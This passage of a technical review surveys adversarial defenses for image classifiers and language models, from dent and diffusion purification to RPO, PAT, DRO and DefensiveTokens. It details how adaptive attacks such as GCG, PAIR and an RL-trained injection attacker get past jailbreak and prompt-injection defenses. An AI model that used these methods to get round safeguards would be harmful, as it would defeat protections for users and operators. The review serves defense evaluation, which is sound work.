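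A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defense. Another was to optimize the wrong loss. One of the thirteen defenses adds noise to an image and checks how far the classifier's scores shift. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks are easy to detect this way because their images are unusually close to the boundary between two classes or unusually far from it. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a small change that would give an image the same scores as a genuine picture from another class. After they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of their attacks, while still rejecting some genuine images by mistake.

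A defense called k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network, it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which activations are kept. The loss then looks like a series of flat steps, and the gradient on one step doesn't show where the next one is. The original evaluation, which included transfer attacks, found 50.0% robust accuracy when the defense was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50%. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the image to smooth out the steps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training alone would have achieved.

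Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses, and that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand. Since then, however, AI agents have broken some image defenses on their own.

### Defenses that change as they run

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argued that any fixed model, even a randomized one, is a "sitting duck" because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it forever. If a classifier gets 2% of ordinary images wrong, an attacker with 10,000 tries needs about 50 to find a mistake and can repeat it in the other 9,950, for an error rate of 99.5%. To keep the error rate under this attack to 5%, the classifier would need to get only about 1 in 10,000 ordinary images wrong. Adversarial training doesn't help against this attacker, and it often slightly raises the error rate on ordinary images.

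Goodfellow proposed a model that keeps changing after deployment. As a toy example, he described a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to answer the same one twice. This stops an attacker from repeating one input that fools the classifier, but a white-box attacker can use a private copy to find thousands of such inputs and submit each one once. Goodfellow therefore hoped for models whose updates are so unpredictable that the attacker's copy soon goes out of date. He expected such a defense to need other measures too, such as query limits and a way to decline doubtful inputs.

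Wang and colleagues built dent two years later in a similar spirit. For each batch of images, dent minimizes the entropy of the classifier's predictions,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the classifier gives to class c. Entropy is high when the classifier wavers (0.69 for two classes at 50% each) and low when it is sure (0.06 at 99% and 1%). Dent lowers it by adjusting a small set of numbers that scale and shift the activations, and in some versions it also blurs the image. Wang and colleagues reasoned that attackers push images across the boundary between classes, and that making predictions more confident moves them away from it. An attacker who takes one step at a time would also be working from a stale gradient, because dent has already moved on. They denied that this was gradient masking, since dent has no randomness or rounding and helps even with a single update.

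Wang and colleagues tested dent on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A version of dent that adapts to each image separately raised robust accuracy from 59.5% to 82.3%, from 43.2% to 71.8% and from 41.4% to 64.4%. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, but ten updates took about 26 times as many operations as running the classifier once. Dent still helped against two adaptive attacks, one that prepared adversarial examples on the classifier without dent and one that mixed attacked images with ordinary ones in a batch.

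Chen and colleagues then tested the per-image version on seven adversarially trained classifiers. When AutoAttack ran on the whole system, one classifier's accuracy was 57.3% without dent and 80.1% with it. They then attacked that classifier without dent, searching for images it would misclassify with high confidence, and tested those images on the version with dent. Accuracy fell to 58.4%. Under this attack, dent's advantage was 0.9 to 2.4 points on six of the seven classifiers and slightly negative on the seventh.

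Dent minimizes the entropy of the model's predictions. A confident wrong prediction already has low entropy, so dent is unlikely to change it and may even reinforce it. Here again, low entropy is a proxy that differs from the real goal of correct classification. AutoAttack usually moves an image just past the decision boundary, which is probably why Wang and colleagues' own transfer attack did less damage.

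Dent also shows one of the signs of gradient masking, despite Wang and colleagues' denial. An attack that ignored dent did much better than AutoAttack did when run directly against dent. A slight sign of this appears in Wang and colleagues' own results, where transferred attacks left a classifier with 50.0% accuracy and direct ones left 50.4%. Dent also returns to the same starting point after each batch and its updates aren't random, so an attacker who submits the same batch twice gets the same answers. It therefore isn't the moving target that Goodfellow had in mind. Chen and colleagues report that an attacker who can also choose which images go together in a batch breaks dent completely.

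They had similar success against a defense that retrains the classifier for each image on the most similar examples from a stored set. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2% to 8.0%. When they built the same defense on an adversarially trained classifier, its accuracy was 39.6%, compared with 44.3% for that classifier alone.

### Nine adaptive defenses, measured again

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest test of this family. It covers nine defenses that run an iterative procedure on every input, either to clean the image or to adjust the model. The attacker had full white-box access but didn't know the random numbers the defense would draw. The main comparison used CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 for eight defenses and a smaller limit for the ninth.

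The table shows seven of the nine defenses. "Classifier alone" is the robust accuracy of the same classifier without the defense, and "cost" is the time to classify an image with the defense relative to the time without it.

| What the defense does | Reported | Re-measured | Classifier alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the image until two altered copies get the same prediction | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
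| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Restores structure that natural images share | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Moves the image towards what a detector rates as clean | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Attacks the classifier's predictions to undo the first attack | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Adds a layer that settles into stable states | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
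| Raises the classifier's confidence in its first guess | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |

Five of the nine defenses started from an adversarially trained classifier. Four of these made the classifier less robust, and the fifth had no effect. The other four defenses started from classifiers with little or no robustness and added some, but none came close to a good adversarially trained model. One raised robustness from 0% to 33.7%, a substantial gain, but made the classifier 176 times slower. Adversarial training had already reached higher figures without that slowdown.

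The original tests had different flaws. The test of the defense that ended at 3.7% relied on an attack that takes a single step on the undefended classifier. Croce and colleagues used BPDA, but averaged the gradient over all the intermediate images that the cleaning procedure produced, so that the attack pushed every stage towards the wrong answer. The original test of the noise-removing defense used BPDA, which was unnecessary because every step of that defense has a usable gradient. Croce and colleagues got much further by using the exact gradient and averaging it over 200 random draws.

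Other researchers had transferred images from AutoAttack without noticing that it returns the original image when it can't fool the undefended classifier. A test against a robust classifier therefore consists mostly of unaltered images. For the defense with the stable layer, this alone accounted for the difference between 60.9% and 52.2%.

Raising the classifier's confidence in its first guess could never have worked as a defense, because it makes the classifier more certain even when that guess is wrong. It does flatten the scores that attackers follow. But Croce and colleagues used an attack that sees only the chosen label, and after 10,000 queries per image, the attack did exactly as well with the defense as without it.

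Croce and colleagues still call adaptive test-time defenses a promising line of research and stress that their results don't refute the idea in general. They suggest that a defense's extra computation could become a strength if it forces attackers to compute even more. In their own results, however, the defense that used the most computation ended with the lowest accuracy. Four years earlier, Athalye and colleagues had argued that a defense isn't more robust just because it makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one. Their argument holds for an attacker with time to spare, but it is too strict if each attempt costs money.

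Later researchers tried to avoid the computation. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) uses the training data to identify, just once, which directions in a classifier's last layer are hardest for an attacker to exploit, and discards the rest. The classifier runs as fast as before, and the paper reports consistent gains on several datasets. Attackers can differentiate through it like any other network, so these gains are easier to check than dent's were.

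### Cleaning images with diffusion models

Defenses that clean images with diffusion models have proved harder to measure. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to drown out the attacker's changes and then uses the diffusion model to clean the image. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the attacker's changes in place, while too much erases what the picture shows.

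In the 2022 tests on CIFAR-10 and two sets of larger images, DiffPure withstood attacks, including BPDA with EoT, much better than earlier cleaning methods and adversarial training did. According to the paper, DiffPure is too slow for real-time use and can't defend against changes in color.

To get exact gradients, an attacker has to work back through every denoising step, and there can be several hundred. The obvious method keeps all the intermediate results in memory. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives the example of a 2 GB diffusion model that needs up to 25 GB for just five steps. The DiffPure tests avoided this problem by using the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the process and needs the same amount of memory for any number of steps. But *NADD* (2026), which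 proposes a newer defense of the same kind, warns that this method can overstate robust accuracy.

BPDA takes less compute but doesn't suit diffusion models well. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how various cleaning steps change ordinary images. Blurring and JPEG compression leave them nearly the same, as BPDA assumes, while diffusion models change them considerably. With diffusion models, skipping the cleaning step in the backward pass therefore gives a gradient that bears little relation to the real one.

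*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and the randomness of the process. These obstacles make attacks harder to compute, but they aren't evidence that harmful changes don't exist. Attackers have since reduced memory use by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) offers another way to get exact gradients and describes these defenses as particularly susceptible once the gradients are accurate.

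*Keep It Real* (2025) reports how much an attack's success can depend on the quality of the gradient. A first attack on a diffusion-based defense failed to produce usable gradients and left accuracy at 69%. A second attack took 100 gradient steps against the cleaning model and the classifier together. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the last 50 steps, with a low of 21.9%. The defense did at least mean that the second attack required substantial computation, taking two days on two A100 processors.

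By November 2026, researchers were testing diffusion models as protection for AI agents that read web pages as images. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), the attack follows the exact gradient through every denoising step and averages over the noise. The researchers continued the attack on 20 web-shop pages to check whether it had run long enough. Accuracy fell another 2.5 points for one defense and another 15 for a second, so the shorter attack had made the second defense look considerably better than it was.

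They also raised the limit to 128/255 on ten pages, and accuracy was still 30% and 35%. A limit that large lets the attacker turn the whole page a uniform gray. Unless an agent shown a gray page would choose correctly about a third of the time, even this careful attack is missing changes that would fool the agent, and the accuracy measured at smaller limits may also be too high. This is only a suspicion, because the test covered so few pages.

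### Why adversarial training held up better

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the developer's own optimization, like the nested search for defensive suffixes. The developer chooses the classifier's weights θ to solve

minimize over θ the average over images x of [the maximum over allowed changes δ of the loss on x + δ].

Throughout training, the developer attacks each training image with projected gradient descent and trains the classifier to label the altered image correctly. This produces an ordinary classifier with different weights. It does not round, randomize or clean the image, so the attacker's gradients still work.

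Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained classifier on CIFAR-10 and couldn't invalidate the claims made for it. The other defense whose figures held up used a variant of the same method, but its claimed accuracy was only about 16%, with a smaller limit on changes to the image. Adversarial training has also improved since then, and a baseline classifier used by Croce and colleagues reached 66.6%.

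Adversarial training is only as good as the attack that the developer trains against. One version of thermometer encoding included adversarial training, but with a weak attack that couldn't work around the encoding. Its reported accuracy under attack was 80%. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. One of the nine defenses that Croce and colleagues tested included a classifier trained on images designed to fool a second network. It scored 65.4% under a common attack and 7.7% under a stronger one. Standard adversarial training does better because its training attack is close to the best known for ordinary classifiers, so later attackers have had less room to improve on it.

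Adversarial training makes classifiers less accurate on unaltered images, though. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an ordinary classifier labeled 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 86% for an adversarially trained one. The leading methods also add between one million and 100 million synthetic images to the 50,000 in the original training set, according to Singh and colleagues. Even the 66.6% classifier gets a third of images wrong under attack, which is far too many if an attacker can choose the image and, as Goodfellow warned, needs only one that works.

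A classifier's robustness is also largely confined to the kind of change the developer trained it against. A classifier trained on L∞ changes has only limited protection against changes that are small by other measures, and larger changes defeat it. With images, researchers can agree on a limit such as 8/255 and train for it. Someone writing a jailbreak can reword the whole request, translate it or spread it over several messages, and no comparable limit covers all of these changes.

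## Defensive prompts optimized before deployment

Developers of language models can't copy adversarial training directly because they have no limit like 8/255 to train against, and producing good jailbreaks for training is slow. Another approach takes less computation and leaves the weights unchanged. Before release, the developer searches once for a short string of tokens or embeddings that makes the model behave well under attack, then attaches it to every prompt. The string adds only a few tokens of computation to each prompt, but an attacker who learns it has a fixed target.

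### How RPO finds its suffix

Zhou and colleagues call their method Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO). It is a practical way to search for the suffix in their nested objective. They ran it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 25 harmful requests and three jailbreaks. One was GCG. Another was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in light of the target's replies. The last was a popular role-play template that people had shared on a website. The suffix has 20 tokens, and the search works like this:

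1. Attach the current suffix to every request.
2. Every 50 steps, generate new GCG and PAIR prompts with the current suffix in place, leaving the template unchanged. For each request, keep the jailbreak with the lowest L_adv, which is the one that makes a compliant answer most likely.
3. Take one step of GCG's token search on the suffix, with L_safe across the 25 requests as the loss, 256 shortlisted replacements for a position and 64 random candidates.
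4. Repeat for 500 steps.

The attacks change only every 50 steps, so the search optimizes the suffix against about ten sets of them. Between changes, the suffix improves against attacks made for an older version of it. The search takes a few hours on one A100 processor. According to Zhou and colleagues, it takes about an eighth of the computation needed to find a GCG suffix, because the models already tend to refuse harmful requests and the defender only has to strengthen that tendency.

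### What RPO achieved at first

Zhou and colleagues tested the suffix on two public benchmarks, JailbreakBench with 100 harmful requests and HarmBench with 400. The table shows attack success rates without and with RPO.

| Model | PAIR on JailbreakBench | PAIR on HarmBench | Average of six attacks on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82% → 16% | 50.3% → 32.5% | 48.0% → 29.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.0% | 9.7% → 3.2% |
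| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 36.3% → 29.4% | 27.2% → 18.5% |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 33.8% → 31.2% | 19.2% → 15.7% |

The JailbreakBench results are impressive, especially for the GPT models, whose weights the search did not use. GCG's success rate fell to 0% on all six models in that test. But the role-play template still worked on Vicuna 70% of the time, compared with 79% without the suffix, even though the search had included that template. Simply having a model rephrase each prompt cut the template's success rate to 15%.

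The suffix wasn't optimized against four of the six HarmBench attacks, so a smaller benefit there is expected. But it was optimized against PAIR, and on GPT-4 it lowered PAIR's success rate by 44 points on the other benchmark and only 2.6 on HarmBench. HarmBench includes kinds of request that the 25 training examples lack, such as copyright infringement, and it uses its own judge. It's hard to tell which difference matters more, but the suffix's benefit may well depend on the type of request as much as on the type of attack.

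The suffix had a small effect on ordinary use. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, fell from 6.57 to 5.96, and GPT-4's fell from 9.32 to 9.20. Sometimes a model commented on the strange suffix in its answer, mainly when the user's message was short. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest adding the suffix only to longer messages, since strong attacks tend to be long. An attacker who knew this rule would look for short attacks.

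### Why RPO's adaptive test was weak

Zhou and colleagues also let the attacker optimize with the suffix in place. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose from 16% to 20% and GCG's from 0% to 1%. On Llama-2, both stayed at 0%. They concluded that RPO withstands adaptive attacks.

But the suffix search had already trained against GCG and PAIR with the suffix in place, so the test mostly repeated the training. GCG had the same budget as on the undefended model, 500 steps with 512 candidates each, and the same goal of making the model open its reply with agreement. Zhou and colleagues mention that the adaptive PAIR attack could get the model to agree without giving a harmful answer. This suggests that the attacker's proxy no longer matched the real goal, and an attacker who noticed would change the proxy. Optimizing the wrong loss was also a common mistake in tests of image defenses.

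Even without a defense, GCG succeeded on only 58% of requests to Vicuna. Zou and colleagues had reported 99 out of 100, though with different requests and a different judge. On the undefended Llama-2, GCG succeeded on only 2%, so its results there can't reveal much about a defense.

The comparison with other defenses was uneven too. Zhou and colleagues tailored an attack to only one rival, a filter for improbable text, and used generic attacks on the others. Nasr and colleagues later attacked RPO with success rates of 96% to 98%.

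### A theorem that rewards stronger attackers

Zhou and colleagues also claim that optimizing their objective is "guaranteed to improve robustness, even on unseen instructions and attacks". The guarantee uses a reward between 0 and 1, where 1 is a safe answer. The attacker used in training is τ, and a new attacker is ζ. U_τ and U_ζ are the undefended model's average rewards under each attack, and D_τ and D_ζ are its average rewards with the suffix trained against τ.

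The benefit of the suffix against the known attacker is D_τ − U_τ. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

benefit against ζ ≥ benefit against τ − √(log(1/δ) / 2n) + np,

where n is the number of requests in the sample and p is the probability that ζ is stronger than τ on a given request. The square root allows for an unlucky sample. With 25 requests and 95% confidence, it comes to about 24 percentage points.

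The last term has a plus sign, so the guaranteed benefit grows as the new attacker gets stronger. But according to the accompanying text, the defense may degrade more when p is high.

The warning is right, and the plus sign comes from a flawed definition. Zhou and colleagues define the benefit against a new attack ζ as D_τ − U_ζ, the defended model's reward under the old attack τ minus the undefended model's reward under ζ. This leaves out D_ζ, the defended model's reward under the new attack. Suppose the undefended model answers safely 60% of the time under the old attack, and the suffix raises this to 90%. A stronger attack then brings the undefended model down to 20%, so the benefit as defined grows from 30 points to 70. If the new attack also brings the defended model down to 20%, the suffix provides no benefit against it, but the formula still gives 70.

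What a developer needs to know is

D_ζ − U_ζ = (D_τ − U_τ) + (U_τ − U_ζ) − (D_τ − D_ζ).

The theorem accounts for the second bracket, the extra damage that the new attack does to the undefended model. It omits the third, the extra damage to the defended model, which an adaptive attacker tries to maximize.

A correct bound depends on q, the share of requests on which the new attack beats the defended model and the old attack doesn't. The new attack's success rate is at most the old one's plus q. The only way to find q is to run the new attack against the defended model, which is an adaptive test.

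The theorem has other problems. The benefit per request can't exceed 1, but the term np is 12.5 with 25 requests and p at 0.5. (An earlier step in the proof divides by n, which would give p.) If the new attacker is weaker than the old one, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefit is at least as large as before, but under their own definition it is smaller, because U_ζ is then higher than U_τ. The definition also lets the defender pick the best suffix for each request, while RPO uses one suffix for all of them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect RPO to keep working against a new attack.

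### Adding harmless prompts to the search

RPO's search uses only harmful requests, so a suffix that made the model refuse everything would get a perfect score. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, put harmless prompts into the objective as well. Their method, Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), looks for a 15-token prefix that minimizes

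α × L(helpful answer to a harmless prompt) + (1 − α) × L(refusal of an attacked prompt),

where L is again the negative log probability. A small α gives more protection and a less useful model. The program alternates between updating a 20-token attack suffix and updating the prefix, for 100 rounds, using 25 harmful requests and 100 ordinary questions that people had typed into a search engine. PAT's attack is therefore never far out of date, but it is always of the GCG type.

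On Vicuna-7B, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 70.8% to 1.8%, and the MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 6.55 to 6.68. A prefix found on two Vicuna models also protected GPT-4, where PAIR's success rate fell from 34% to 2%. These attackers didn't know the prefix. Mo and colleagues regard robustness to white-box attackers as more an ideal than a practical goal, but they also tested an attacker who knew both the weights and the defense. The table shows the results for Vicuna-7B. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks from hand-written ones, and TAP resembles PAIR but explores several lines of rewriting at once.

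| Attack | No defense | PAT, attacker unaware of it | PAT, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% |

Attacks were about eleven times as successful on average when the attacker knew the defense, but PAT still stopped two thirds of the attacks that would have worked on the undefended model. RPO is also a short string of real tokens, found by nearly the same search, yet in its own test the adaptive attacker gained only one to four points. This smaller gain seems more likely to be due to a weaker test than to a much stronger string.

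### Moving a prompt along the refusal direction

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, studied why hand-written safety prompts work. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of harmful and harmless questions around the same verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge, and recorded the activations of eight chat models at the end of each question. Harmful and harmless questions already fell into different regions without a safety prompt. Adding one pushed both groups towards the region where the models refuse, without separating them further. This explains why safety prompts also cause needless refusals. With Llama 2's official safety prompt, Llama-2-chat refused 21% of the harmless questions, up from 4%.

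Their method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), tries to push the two groups in opposite directions. It condenses the activations x into four numbers g(x) and fits a refusal score

f(x) = w · g(x) + b,

where w is the refusal direction. The embeddings of an ordinary safety prompt then become adjustable numbers θ. For a harmful question, gradient descent minimizes

−log σ(f(x_θ) − f(x_0)),

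where x_0 and x_θ are the activations with the original and the adjusted prompt, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. This raises the refusal score. For a harmless question, 1 − σ replaces σ and the score goes down. A further term discourages changes to the rest of the activations. Without it, the models' win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, dropped from 63.5% to 52.6%.

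DRO needs no example answers, and 200 questions were enough to train it. Across the eight models, compliance with harmful requests from AdvBench fell from 10.3% with the original safety prompt to 1.4%, and refusals of harmless questions fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. With GCG suffixes added to the requests, the models complied 54.1% of the time with no safety prompt, 13.3% with the original one and 3.1% with DRO. But all of these suffixes came from an attack on Llama-2-chat, and nobody re-optimized them against DRO. An attacker with the weights could look for a wording of a harmful request whose four numbers resemble those of a harmless question. DRO would then probably make the model less likely to refuse the request.

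Zheng and colleagues also tried to convert the optimized embeddings back into text by finding the nearest real tokens. Of 24 optimized prompts, 18 converted to exactly the original safety prompt and six differed slightly. The improvement comes from small shifts in the embeddings, to points between tokens that can't be typed as text.

### The three defenses on other models

*Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods on five models. Each cell in the table gives the average success rate of nine attacks, followed by the share of 500 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered properly. In one such prompt, a student who has "bombed" a test asks for help apologizing.

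| Model | No defense | PAT | RPO | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8% / 94% | 5.7% / 76% | 2.6% / 71% | 1.6% / 92% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5% / 91% | 62.1% / 87% | 58.0% / 98% | 40.1% / 95% |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.4% / 91% | 21.3% / 79% | 3.0% / 12% | 16.2% / 85% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.6% / 69% | 8.7% / 68% | 3.5% / 70% | 6.1% / 76% |
| OpenChat 7B | 71.2% / 96% | 69.3% / 96% | 71.4% / 89% | 62.9% / 98% |

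RPO and PAT made almost no difference on OpenChat and DeepSeek, which comply with most attacks. This fits the idea that these strings amplify a model's existing refusals, since a model with weak safety training has few refusals to amplify. RPO protected Vicuna by making it refuse nearly everything, which is the failure that PAT's harmless prompts are meant to prevent.

These figures need some caution because Obidov and colleagues were promoting their own defense, and some of their results are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. They reported that RPO cut Vicuna's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 55% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Zhou and colleagues had measured a fall from 50% to 49%. A gap that large suggests a different suffix or a different way of inserting it. On the same version of OpenChat, GCG succeeded against DRO 4% of the time in Zheng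 and colleagues' test and 58% of the time in Obidov and colleagues' test. Neither test re-optimized the attacks against the defenses, so the difference comes from the attack prompts and the setup, and adaptive attackers could presumably do better still.

### DefensiveTokens

A defense against prompt injection can't rely on refusals, because the model should still do the user's legitimate task. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore train for the right answer to that task. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who tested dent.) The model's provider adds five special tokens to the vocabulary and optimizes only their embeddings. Developers can put these tokens in front of the input for protection, or leave them out and get exactly the original model.

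For a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, the defense consists of 20,480 adjustable numbers, written t. The loss for an input x and a desired answer y is

L(t) = −log p(y | t, x).

The training set has 51,000 tasks. Half are unchanged, and in the other half the data contains an injected instruction in one of two hand-written styles, while y remains the answer to the user's task. The undefended model writes the answers, which keeps the defended model's style close to the original. Training takes an hour on four A100 processors.

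The optimized embeddings are much larger than those of ordinary tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the absolute values in an ordinary token's embedding add up to 34 on average and 47 at most. For DefensiveTokens, the average is 4,332, about 127 times as large. Chen and colleagues take this as a hint that no tokens in the vocabulary could do the same job. However, most of the size was there before training began. Each embedding starts as 4,096 random draws from a standard normal distribution, and their absolute values add up to about 3,270.

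Starting from large random values helps but isn't necessary for security. A single embedding that started this way cut the success rate of hand-written injections on Llama 3.1 from 69% to 0.5%, while one that started as the embedding of a space cut it to 7.7%. But 20 embeddings that started from an ordinary English instruction cut it to 0%, and answer quality fell by about three points. The embeddings' position matters more than their starting size. Five embeddings at the end of the input also stopped every injection, but the model's win rate against a reference model fell from 29% to 5%.

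### DefensiveTokens against other defenses

Chen and colleagues tested four open models. On TaskTracker, a benchmark with 31,000 hand-written injections, the average attack success rate was 27% without a defense and 0.24% with DefensiveTokens. With defenses that retrain the weights, it was between 0.20% and 0.51%.

They then ran GCG on a smaller benchmark, with an attacker who knew the five embeddings, computed gradients through them, and tried to make the model print one particular word. The average success rate was 95.2% without a defense and 48.8% with DefensiveTokens, which had stopped nearly all the hand-written injections.

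The table gives the GCG results for each model. TextGrad repeatedly rewrites a readable system prompt, following another language model's criticism. StruQ trains either all of the model's weights or a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, using the same kind of examples as DefensiveTokens. SecAlign also penalizes answers that follow the injection, and here it uses a LoRA adapter too.

| Model | No defense | TextGrad | DefensiveTokens | StruQ, adapter | StruQ, all weights | SecAlign |
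|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 31.6% | 37.5% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2% | 92.8% | 24.6% | 10.1% | 17.3% | 1.0% |
| Falcon3 7B | 94.2% | 70.8% | 59.4% | 73.1% | 48.8% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.7% | 82.6% | 73.6% | 65.4% | 46.2% | 64.9% |

Against GCG, retraining the weights is clearly better than DefensiveTokens on the two Llama models, with a more than tenfold difference on Llama 3. On Falcon3, DefensiveTokens did better than both adapters, and on Qwen2.5 they did worse than every retrained version. Chen and colleagues call DefensiveTokens comparable in security to training-time defenses, which is fair for hand-written injections, but for GCG it depends on the model.

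TextGrad's prompt defended Llama 3 better than DefensiveTokens did, but it made the model's answers much worse. On another benchmark, they won only 1.1% of comparisons with the undefended model's answers, where 50% would be a tie. On Qwen2.5, the optimized prompt cut answer quality by more than half, and hand-written injections worked slightly more often than before, 97.6% of the time, up from 93.3%.

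A simple hand-written prompt can sometimes work better than an optimized one. In InjecAgent, a test where injections try to make an assistant call a harmful tool, 15.8% of attacks on Qwen2.5 succeeded with DefensiveTokens, compared with 11.7% when a hand-written sentence after the data reminded the model of its task. DefensiveTokens did better than the reminder on the other three models, where 0.6% to 2.7% of attacks got past them.

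### What access to embeddings is worth

A provider who can insert any embedding has two advantages over an attacker who has to type. The search is much easier, because gradient descent can adjust all 20,480 numbers at every step. The provider can also use embeddings far from those of any real token, so an attacker who can put a fake system message in a web page still can't write text that turns into a DefensiveToken.

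TextGrad differs from DefensiveTokens in both its search method and its use of real tokens, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the continuous embeddings. A fairer comparison would run a GCG-style token search on the DefensiveTokens loss, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

Continuous access isn't enough by itself. Zheng and colleagues trained a continuous safety prompt in the conventional way, on example answers to 200 questions. Under attack from transferred GCG suffixes, Llama-2-chat complied with 27% of harmful requests with this prompt, compared with 2% without any safety prompt. Obidov and colleagues trained a fixed embedding and inserted it in one of the model's middle layers. The average attack then succeeded 79% of the time on OpenChat and 47% on Vicuna, both higher than with no defense.

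The attacker still moves second and can tailor the injection to the finished embeddings. Training did little to protect the embeddings against such attacks, because it minimized the average loss over two styles of hand-written injection. The search for RPO's suffix included GCG attacks, whereas DefensiveTokens were exposed to GCG only in testing. Training the embeddings against GCG would be an obvious improvement, but it would be slow.

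DefensiveTokens might also meet Carlini and colleagues' conditions for a secret key. A new set of embeddings takes an hour to train, and a model that outputs only text has no direct way to reveal them. Chen and colleagues trained five different sets for Llama 3.1, and with each set, hand-written injections succeeded between 1.5% and 4.2% of the time on one benchmark. If an attack on one set usually failed on another, a provider could change sets regularly. But image attacks often carried over between randomized versions of a defense, so whether attacks carry over between sets would need testing. The provider would also have to keep the embeddings private, whereas Chen and colleagues propose publishing them with the model.

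### Later tests and successors

Others have begun to use the method. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes training 20 DefensiveTokens for Llama 3.1 8B.

Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, tested DefensiveTokens on the same model and found a side effect that the original evaluation had missed. The test adds an extra question to a task, which the model should answer if the user asks it but ignore if it is hidden in the data. Llama 3.1 answered the user's extra question 91.3% of the time without a defense and 55.3% with DefensiveTokens. The model had apparently learned, in part, to ignore extra requests regardless of their source. DefensiveTokens also let through 36.5% of the attacks in TensorTrust, a collection of injections that people wrote for an online game, compared with 68.9% for the undefended model.

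Penman's own defense marks the text that the model should distrust. The software around a model can usually identify which words came from a web page or an email. Small trained adapters change the activations at those words only, and the model's weights stay frozen. On Llama 3.1, this cut the TensorTrust figure to 4.4%, and the model still answered the user's extra question 89.3% of the time. On the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the defense reduced the success rate of hand-written injections on one benchmark from 99.0% to 0.5%. GCG with access to the weights still succeeded on 72% of 50 items from that benchmark, but 300 steps of adversarial training for the adapters reduced this to 14%.

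Retraining the whole model also has drawbacks. In *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), retraining Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign reduced the share of injected instructions it carried out from 49.1% to 0.7%. But the share of cases in which the model ignored the embedded text altogether rose from 7.7% to 26.1%, which is a problem when the user wants that text translated or summarized.

Retrained models can also fail against adaptive attackers. *PISmith* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a successor to SecAlign. Static attacks rarely worked, and programs that search for better wording had average success rates between 11% and 21% per attempt. The attacking model, trained on only 100 examples, averaged 87% across 13 benchmarks and reached 100% within ten attempts.

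*SecOPD* (2026), which shares two authors with DefensiveTokens, returns to training the model's weights. It gives the model feedback on each token of its answer, encouraging tokens that fit the user's task and suppressing those that appear only because of the injection. The strongest adaptive attack tested succeeded about a tenth as often against SecOPD as against the previous best defense.

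## Defenses that compute a new adjustment for each prompt

Unlike a fixed defensive prompt, which gives attackers an unchanging target, a per-input defense adjusts to each request. Some of these defenses search for better embeddings while the user waits. Others run a small trained network on the prompt or correct the activations at every token. Their developers often report attack success rates below 1%, but nearly always against attacks that were not designed with the defense in mind.

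### Estimating a gradient from noise

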